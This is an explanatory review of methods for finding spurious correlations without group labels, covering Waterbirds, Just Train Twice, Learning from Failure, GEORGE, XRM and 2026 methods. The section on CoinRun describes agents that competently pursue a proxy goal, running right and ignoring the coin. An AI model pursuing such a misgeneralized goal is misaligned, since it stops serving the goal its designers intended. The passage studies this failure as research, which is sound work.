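# Finding spurious correlations without group labels, and whether the methods extend to agents trained in generated worlds

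## What is a spurious correlation, and why look for one without group labels?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the data and the correct answer that holds in the training examples but is not part of the task. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a program can identify most cows by the grass but fail on a cow in a desert. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) compare such programs to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. They trace many of these links to the way people select data, and add that neural networks tend to learn the simplest predictive pattern, relevant or not.

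A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on examples with known correct labels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct label and ℓ is a penalty for error. Every example counts equally in that sum. Using a feature that gives the right answer for 95 examples in 100 lowers the loss quickly, and the formula doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

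A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together, and the network's last layer computes the label from the embedding. Jiang and colleagues report that models often encode spurious features early in training, and that traces of them stay in the embedding even after the model has learned the features that matter. Several of the search methods depend on those traces.

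### The Waterbirds task

The standard test case is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

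The background here is the spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A group label is an annotation that says which group an image belongs to. The correlation does not hold for waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

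A classifier can have high average accuracy and still get most of the exceptions to a spurious correlation wrong, which is why worst-group accuracy is needed. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 950 fit the correlation and 50 are exceptions, and a classifier gets 99% of the first kind and 40% of the second right. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9605, or about 96%. A classifier that ignored the background and got 96% of both kinds right would have almost the same average. Raising the first classifier's accuracy on the exceptions to 99% would raise its average by only about three points. The 40% can also hide a lower accuracy on one group, because the exceptions contain two groups. If the classifier gets 3 of 15 waterbirds on land and 17 of 35 landbirds on water right, its accuracy on the exceptions is still 40%, but its worst-group accuracy is 20%.

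Real networks behave much like the invented one. Sagawa and colleagues ran standard training on Waterbirds and two other tasks. One was deciding whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The other was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where contradictions tend to contain words such as "never".

| Task | Spurious attribute | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
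|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks scored at least 99.9% on the training images in every group. They had fitted the exceptions too, so an engineer who inspected their training errors would have found almost none. But when training stopped early, after one pass through the Waterbirds data, the network classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, while its average training accuracy was 86.2%.

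Group labels make the fault much easier to repair. Sagawa and colleagues had a group label for every training image, so they could minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). After they tuned both methods, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for standard training, but its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

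Tuning a model is easier on Waterbirds than it would be on most real data. Its makers controlled the backgrounds, so they could place half of each bird type on water and half on land in the validation and test sets. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on Waterbirds and on a version with corrected labels, and still selects models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. It also reports that most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species inside the minority group changed. A model with a high worst-group score can therefore still perform poorly on some subsets of the defined groups.

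### Why the group labels are usually missing

One reason to look for spurious correlations without group labels is that the labels are expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for toxic online comments, which may come to treat any mention of certain demographic groups as a sign of toxicity. To label the groups, annotators would have to record every identity mentioned in each comment, on top of the toxicity label the task already requires. Each additional yes-or-no attribute also doubles the number of groups, so five such attributes and a two-way label give 64 groups.

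The other reason, which would remain even if annotation were free, is that whoever writes the labels must already know which attribute to record. Sagawa and colleagues say they formed their groups from prior knowledge of the correlations. That knowledge can be imprecise. In a further experiment on hair colour, they withheld the gender attribute and supplied "wearing lipstick" instead, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right attribute and 37.8% for standard training. But someone still had to think of including lipstick, which is a close proxy for gender in celebrity photographs.

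In less familiar data, nobody may have a good guess about what the spurious correlations are. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a large chest X-ray collection in which hospital tags, stripes and medical devices might all correlate with particular diagnoses, though no group labels record them. They also note that some patterns can be too fine for human annotators to perceive. A search that starts from a list of suspected correlations will not find those patterns.

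### Repair, discovery and proof

Work on this problem mixes three tasks that need different evidence: repair, discovery and proof. Repair means improving a model's accuracy on the exceptions, which does not require knowing what the spurious attribute is. *Just Train Twice*, for instance, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong. This produces a better classifier but does not identify what was wrong with the first one. Discovery means finding the correlation and naming it, for example "the background is water". Proof means showing that the model relies on the named feature, most directly by a counterfactual test, in which the researcher changes only that feature and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

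Success at one of these jobs is little evidence of success at the others. Owners who repair a model may still be unable to warn anyone about the same flaw in the next dataset. A correlation can also be present in the data and easy to describe even though the model doesn't use it. Jiang and colleagues list repair without group labels and automated detection as separate open problems. Someone who wants to know what a system has learned, as is usual with agents, needs to discover the correlation and prove that the system uses it.

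### An agent that ran past the coin

A classifier answers one input at a time, whereas an agent acts over many steps. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and it sometimes receives a reward, a number its designers use to mark success. One run from start to finish is called an episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward, and a correlation between some feature of its surroundings and the reward can mislead it.

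The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Memorising a route didn't help with so many levels, and the agents became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

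Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. "Get to the right-hand side" was a proxy goal that required nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour outside it. The reward was correct throughout. To separate this failure from incompetence, their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is if its policy pursues some goal with how probable it is if the policy has none. Misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and the path is more probable, on average, under the first explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave goal pursuit a probability of 0.9999 when the agent reliably walked to the wrong square, and 0.07 when it wandered. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

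They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying shares of the training levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agents ran past the coin far less often at test time, and less often still with larger shares. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

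Exceptions had a large effect here at 2% of the data, while 5% left the Waterbirds classifier at 60%. The two cases differ in too many ways to compare directly, but one possible reason is the number of exceptions. 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, while the bird classifier had only 56 waterbirds on land, few enough to memorise. A little variety is not always enough for agents, either. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

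It is less certain how thoroughly the original CoinRun agents ignored the coin. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so both teams estimated how often that happens by making the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues found nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from this baseline, which suggests that the coin still influenced them slightly.

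Because the coin always lay beside a wall in training, the agents might have learned to run to the wall rather than to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it to the right. The researchers could run this counterfactual test because they already had both explanations in mind.

### Shortcuts as misgeneralized goals

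Shah and colleagues argue that the bird classifier and the CoinRun agent show the same kind of failure. Training selects a function from inputs to outputs, whether from images to labels or from observations to actions. Two functions can score equally well on the training data and disagree elsewhere, and which of them training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance. Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing that task well. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

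On this reading, several well-known shortcuts in image classification are misgeneralized goals. A skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, so it had learned the goal of detecting rulers instead of the intended goal of detecting tumours. A pneumonia classifier gave higher risk scores to X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients, so one can say that it had learned to detect the hospital. A model whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow used the snow to tell wolves from huskies.

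The word "competently" is hard to justify for these image classifiers. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model could do the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning, but the only capability they list for all these image cases is "image feature detection". That does not establish that the lesion classifier could have recognised a tumour. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say that failures of goal and failures of capability are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, which is how classifiers are trained. An agent that crosses a whole level and jumps every obstacle gives much better evidence of skill than a single wrong label does. The dispute matters little for finding the correlation, though, because a coin at the end of a level corresponds to a waterbird on water, and a coin halfway along to a waterbird on land.

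In CoinRun, the researchers planted the correlation themselves and knew which object to move. Agents can now also train in worlds generated by a learned model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3. In these worlds, a feature may accompany the reward even though no designer put it there. Could methods built for classifiers find such a correlation in agent experience that no one has inspected?

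## How can a model's own mistakes reveal the hidden groups?

Without group labels, a method needs another way to find the examples where a spurious rule fails. The most common way is to train a deliberately limited model and collect the examples it gets wrong. If the spurious rule is easier to learn than the real one, a model with little training or little capacity will follow the spurious rule, and most of its mistakes should be examples where that rule fails.

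*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this reasoning on handwritten digits, coloured so that 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% when they were also unrelated in training. When the task was to name the colour instead, with the digit as the spurious attribute, accuracy barely changed (99.97% compared with 100%), because colour is easier to learn than the digit. When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on images with the usual colour soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell. In the reversed task, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

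Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) explain the delay mathematically in *Complexity Matters*. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples, and part of the network already predicts as well as it can from that feature. In their simplified model, the training signal for the real feature then shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal strength, or 19% when λ = 0.95. It shrinks because predicting from the spurious feature has already removed most of the error that the network would otherwise learn from.

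A classifier's capacity also affects how many mistakes it makes on the worst group. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) trained two small classifiers for Waterbirds on fixed embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The linear classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on average but only 7.9% on the worst group. The two-layer network reached 96.0% on average and 60.8% on the worst group.

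### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, turns this premise into four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for T epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. They form the error set E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once. (This λ is a weight and has nothing to do with the λ above.)
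4. Train a new model on that set in the standard way.

The final model therefore minimises

λ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all other examples.

With λ = 1 this is standard training.

The first model has to stop training early because a large network eventually fits the exceptions too, which leaves the error set empty. Group DRO has a similar problem even though it has the group labels. It minimizes the worst group's loss, max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. Sagawa and colleagues point out that once the average training loss is close to zero, the worst group's is too, so there is little left to reduce. They had to stop training early or add a strong penalty on large parameters.

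What counts as early depends on the other settings. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues obtained their best results with T = 60 and λ = 100. Even after 60 epochs, a very low learning rate and a heavy penalty on large parameters kept the model from fitting the exceptions. The final model did well when T was between 40 and 60 and worse when T was much lower or higher. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, the best values were T = 1 and λ = 50.

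Their 2021 comparison covered four datasets: the three from Sagawa and colleagues and CivilComments, the toxic-comment task. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
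| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

All these methods, including standard training, used a validation set with group labels for tuning, so none of the results is entirely independent of those labels. JTT's average accuracy was also about four points lower than standard training's.

Liu and colleagues say that JTT closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. That figure is the average of about 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is the least impressive, because they also found that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on that dataset. Without CivilComments, the average is 68%.

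### What the error set contains

To see why JTT works, Liu and colleagues used the group labels to examine the Waterbirds error set. The worst group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training images. The error set caught 87.5% of that group, and 19.1% of the set belonged to it. Per 10,000 training images, then, about 120 show a waterbird on land, and about 105 of these are in an error set of about 550. The rest of the set follows from how over-represented each group was:

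| Group | Per 10,000 training images | In the error set | Share of the new training set (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 120 | 105 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 380 | 145 | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2,200 | 290 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 7,300 | 8 | 13% |

More than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, which aren't exceptions because the background correctly predicts the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the training images.

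Upweighting the error set still repairs the model, and the last column of the table suggests why. In the original data, waterbirds appear in about 85% of the images with water and 1.6% of those with land, so the background predicts the bird type very well. After the upweighting, the figures are roughly 68% and 57%, and the background is almost useless as a predictor. The waterbirds on water in the error set are important to this balance. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. By the same arithmetic, waterbirds would then make up only about 13% of the water images but still 57% of the land images, reversing the correlation.

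Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which images are in the set. They replaced each image with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. The number of images from each group matters, but the particular images that the first model got wrong do not seem to.

JTT's error set does not directly show that the model relies on the background. About 95% of the landbirds in the error set are on water, compared with 5% of all landbirds. An engineer without group labels could miss this, because nearly three quarters of the images in the set are waterbirds and the obvious description is that the model is bad at waterbirds. JTT has no step that makes the comparison, so someone would have to separate the two labels and then think of looking at the background.

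In CivilComments, the first model's errors separated comments by label but not by identity. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data for all eight identities that annotators had recorded, and non-toxic comments were rare in the error set whichever identity they mentioned. Because the errors were almost all toxic comments, most of the improvement on CivilComments probably came from giving the rarer label more weight.

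### Updating the choice during training

JTT chooses its examples once, while CVaR DRO (named after "conditional value at risk", a measure from finance) chooses again at every training step. It minimises the average loss on the fraction α of examples where the model is currently doing worst. If α is about the smallest group's share of the data, this loss is an upper bound on the average loss of any group, whatever the groups are.

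In practice, the worst fraction also contains many examples from other groups. On Waterbirds, where the best α was 0.2, Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples CVaR DRO selected during training, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points, CVaR DRO selected only 20% of all the waterbirds on land.

To test whether the changing selection was the cause, Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. With updates every 50 epochs it was 88.6%, slightly better than with a fixed set. They don't explain why more frequent updates hurt accuracy. Exceptions may drop out of the set once the model starts getting them right, and so lose their extra weight too early.

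Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks at the same time, one of them biased on purpose. The biased network's loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each example's influence by p^q, so the network concentrates on examples it already predicts well. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, and one at p = 0.04 keeps 20%.

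The other network's training weights each example by L_B / (L_B + L_D), where L_B is the biased network's loss and L_D is its own. Suppose a waterbird stands on land, the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 5%, and the other network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. If the same bird were on water and the biased network gave "waterbird" 95% while the other network still gave it 50%, the weight would be 0.07.

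The deliberate bias is essential to LfF. The full method reached 74.0% accuracy on the coloured digits, but with an ordinary loss in the biased network, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary network also learns some of the real rule, so its mistakes reveal the hidden groups less clearly. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, LfF gained 30 points over standard training on CelebA but hardly more than one on CivilComments.

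### Dividing the data into groups

A method can try to reconstruct the groups, rather than weight single examples, and then pass them to an algorithm such as group DRO. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) starts from the idea that a real rule should hold equally well in every part of the data, whereas a spurious one need not. It takes a fixed reference model, usually the product of standard training, and looks for the split of the training data into two "environments" across which the model's rule is least stable.

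The rule is stable if the same output from the reference model goes with the same average label in both environments. Formally, E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every value h, where Φ(x) is the model's output for input x. EIIL gives each example a probability of belonging to the first environment and adjusts those probabilities to violate this equality as much as possible.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model looks only at the background, the least stable division puts all the examples whose label agrees with the background in one environment and all the others in the second. Water then always appears with waterbirds in the first environment and with landbirds in the second, so a new model that has to do well in both cannot rely on it. In this case the second environment contains exactly the images the reference model gets wrong, so EIIL picks out the same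 images as an ideal run of JTT. On Waterbirds, the environments EIIL inferred mostly followed this pattern, and worst-group accuracy was 18% higher than with standard training. If the reference model uses both the background and the bird, the method may still work, but the proof no longer applies.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that relies on a trained model's embeddings more than on its mistakes. GEORGE trains a standard model, reduces the embeddings of the training examples to fewer dimensions, and clusters them within each label. The clusters then serve as groups for group DRO. Sohoni and colleagues argue that because a model's answer depends only on the embedding, the model would be equally accurate on two kinds of waterbird if their embeddings had the same distribution. A large difference in accuracy therefore means that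 the distributions differ, and clustering could detect that difference.

Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These tend to be the rare groups on which the model fails, so the researchers searched for more clusters than they expected and then filtered out the meaningless ones. Across four image datasets, their method, GEORGE, reduced the error rate on the worst group by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true group labels reduced it by 51%. Clustering embeddings from a large pretrained model improved the results considerably, in some cases almost to the level of group DRO.

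Clusters are easier to interpret than an error set because their members resemble one another. In a model that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, benign lesions photographed with a brightly coloured patch clustered separately from those without one. A person still has to look at the images and recognise the patch.

### Methods from 2026

Methods that rely on an early model must all choose when to stop training it. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this choice by using a fully trained model. By then the training errors have disappeared, but he argues that the network applies a shared rule to ordinary examples and has memorised the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on the exceptions more fragile. He blurs every training image and records whether the predicted label changes.

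On Waterbirds, the model's answer changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then divided each label into changed and unchanged images and trained a new model, sampling all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups instead. Because landbirds on land are numerous, only 169 of the 462 changed images came from the minority groups, but giving extra weight to the other 293 did little harm.

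The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. The explanation is also open to doubt. A strong blur removes the details of a bird but keeps the background colour of sea or forest, so even if the model had properly learned to recognise a gull on land, blurring might change its answer. The method would then depend on the spurious attribute still being visible after the blur, and it might not work for a small hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

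Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the division into the classifier. Their neural classification tree (NCT) begins with one output for each label. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the model got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong, and training continues with the branches as new labels. The tree can split again in the same way. For each image, the finished model returns both a label and a branch, such as "landbird, hard".

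On Waterbirds, NCT's hard landbird branch captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and its hard waterbird branch captured 74% of the waterbirds on land. NCT's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, without group labels even for tuning. GEORGE, which also uses no group labels, reached 76.2% and 53.7% in the same comparison. On a digit task where one digit was rare, NCT scored 93.7%, slightly below standard training. It also separated the groups less well on skin lesions, where the hard benign branch captured only 47% of the benign images without a coloured patch.

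Garg and colleagues also produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced each branch. In their sample images, the easy waterbird branch depended on the water and the hard one on the bird's body. The maps come closer than JTT to identifying the spurious feature, though a person must interpret them. A hard branch can still mix typical examples with the exceptions. About 8% of landbirds on land fell outside the easy landbird branch, and in a dataset with the same proportions as Waterbirds, they could outnumber the landbirds on water that the hard branch is meant to isolate.

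### When the premise fails

Garg and colleagues derive how many of a first model's mistakes should be exceptions. Let ρ be the share of examples that fit the correlation, and let the model follow the spurious attribute except in a small share ε of cases. The proportion of exceptions among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. But the result is sensitive to ε, because there are so many more ordinary examples. At ε = 0.05 it falls to 50%, close to the roughly 46% in JTT's Waterbirds error set.

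If the spurious rule is much harder to learn than the real one, these methods find nothing, but the model also hardly relies on the spurious rule. The reversed digit task was such a case. The methods have trouble when the two rules are about equally hard. Qiu and colleagues studied this with strings of +1s and −1s, in which they could set the difficulty of each rule. In one setting, the real label was the product of ten entries, and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The network learned the short product much earlier than the long one. JTT identified the exceptions in cases like this, and so did a related method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), which groups examples by the network's outputs in the first epochs.

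Qiu and colleagues then tested real and spurious rules that a network learns in stages, so it learned parts of both together. The overlap between the predicted and true exceptions (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and upweighting the predicted ones did not improve worst-group accuracy. An image dataset with harder features gave the same result. Yet a spurious feature of nearly the same difficulty as the real one still slowed the learning of the real one, so a correlation can do harm without producing the early mistakes that would reveal it. Qiu and colleagues add that the spurious features in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the real ones, so good results on Waterbirds are little evidence that a method works when the two are similarly difficult.

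*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of early training, that how quickly a network learns an exception depends on how strong the real and spurious features are in that example. The network might learn an image of a large, clear gull in front of a faint strip of forest about as quickly as an ordinary image, in which case it might never enter the error set.

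Sometimes a first model makes many mistakes that have nothing to do with the correlation. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, the figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the first model got about 30% of the training examples wrong. The worst group made up 1.0% of the data and only 2.2% of the error set. JTT also closed less of the gap on MultiNLI than on the other datasets.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because networks learn them late too, as Nam and colleagues note. If a two-label dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are exceptions and 300, chosen at random, are mislabelled, a first model that follows the spurious rule perfectly will appear to make 394 mistakes. Of these, 97 are correctly labelled exceptions and 297 are mislabelled ordinary examples. If JTT then repeats each of the 394 examples 100 times, the mislabelled ordinary examples outweigh the correctly labelled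 exceptions by about three to one. Tuning would probably lead to a much smaller λ, the number of repeats, but then the exceptions would gain less too. Kumar's blur test could also confuse the two, since a network has to memorise a wrong label in much the same way as an exception.

If the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, the model's mistakes can't reveal the hidden groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a test using pictures with an easy digit above a harder image, where either half predicted the label perfectly during training. The network used only the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group at test time. Its training errors could not have revealed this, because using either half gave the right answer for every training picture, and the pictures gave no way to tell which half was intended.

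## How much group information do these methods still use?

JTT and Learning from Failure train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose both methods' settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. To see how much this mattered, they retuned three methods for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
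|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 40.6% | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

Without the labels, all three methods did worse than standard training did with them (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

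The labelled set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set probably helped. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, 119 images include about 14 waterbirds on land, while a sample with the training proportions would include one or two.

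*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt et al., 2023) notes that anyone who has a set of examples with group labels could use it to retrain a network's last layer, which already gives very good worst-group accuracy.

### Why average accuracy selects the wrong model

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why tuning for average accuracy fails. First, a validation set drawn from the same source as the training set contains the same correlation, so a model that relies on that correlation scores well on both. Second, early stopping can end training too soon. In the paper's Waterbirds run, accuracy on ordinary images fell for a while as accuracy on the exceptions rose. Average accuracy fell too, so a rule that stops training when average accuracy drops would have ended the run while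 the model was improving on the exceptions.

The price of unawareness is a ratio that measures how much worst-group accuracy is lost when settings are chosen without group labels. It divides the best worst-group accuracy among the tested settings by the worst-group accuracy of the settings with the best average validation accuracy, so a value of 1 means no loss. On Waterbirds, the price was 1.36 for JTT and 1.32 for Learning from Failure. The JTT model selected by average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, about the same as standard training at 44.9%.

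### Combinations that never occur in training

Reweighting also depends on which groups appear in the training data. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, point out that many of these methods assume the data contains every combination of label and attribute. If it contains red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes, there are no blue cubes to upweight.

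They tested this with photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The classifier had to name the object's shape, and each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training. The test set contained every combination of shape and colour equally often. The validation set lacked the same combinations as the training set, so group labels gave no advantage in tuning.

| Colours per shape | Combinations covered | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | uLA |
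|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

Standard training, JTT and group DRO all scored close to the share of combinations covered. A classifier would get that score if it classified every familiar combination correctly and every new one incorrectly.

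The last column is the researchers' own method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It first uses self-supervised pretraining to teach a network embeddings from images without labels, then trains a linear classifier on those embeddings to predict the label. Because this classifier is so simple, it tends to rely on the spurious attribute, so uLA uses its predictions in place of the missing attribute labels.

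The final model starts from the same pretrained network. During training, uLA adds η log p(y | b) to the model's score for each label y, where b is the simple classifier's answer, p(y | b) is the fraction of training images with that answer that have label y, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 95% of the images that the simple classifier calls waterbirds are waterbirds. With η = 1, the adjustment raises the "waterbird" score on each of them by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, relative to the "landbird" score. The final model gains little by learning the background, since the adjustment already supplies that information. To classify a landbird on water correctly, it has to overcome the difference by recognising the bird. After training, uLA removes the adjustment.

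For tuning, uLA divides the validation images into cells by true label and the simple classifier's prediction, then uses the average or lowest accuracy across these cells. On a set of corrupted photographs, this score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy averaged over the true groups. The correlation was 0.69 when the predictions came instead from a network trained with ordinary supervision. Such a network can fit the whole training set and so make too few mistakes to be useful.

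The robotic-arm results are weaker evidence for the substitute labels than they appear. When Tsirigotis and colleagues gave uLA the true colours instead of the substitute labels, it did even better, by a large margin. They conclude that uLA's advantage on this task came from the pretraining, and that extracting the spurious attribute when combinations are missing remains an open problem.

### Mistakes on data the model has not seen

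Pezeshki and colleagues' cross-risk minimisation (XRM) doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network can memorise exceptions only in its own half, so its mistakes on the other half are better evidence of the rule it has learned.

XRM also makes the networks more biased as they train. It replaces an example's label with the answer of the network that did not train on it, with probability

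(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1),

where p is that network's confidence in its answer and n is the number of labels. With two labels, an answer given with 95% confidence replaces the original label 90% of the time, and one given with 55% confidence replaces it 10% of the time. If one network confidently calls a gull in a forest a landbird, the other network will usually train on "landbird" for that image, and so come to rely more on the background itself.

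After training, XRM puts an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong and in the other if both get it right. Each combination of label and environment then serves as a group for group DRO. To choose the networks' settings, XRM takes the pair that has changed the most labels by the end of training.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human-annotated ones. JTT without validation labels averaged 58.9%, below the 63.9% from standard training.

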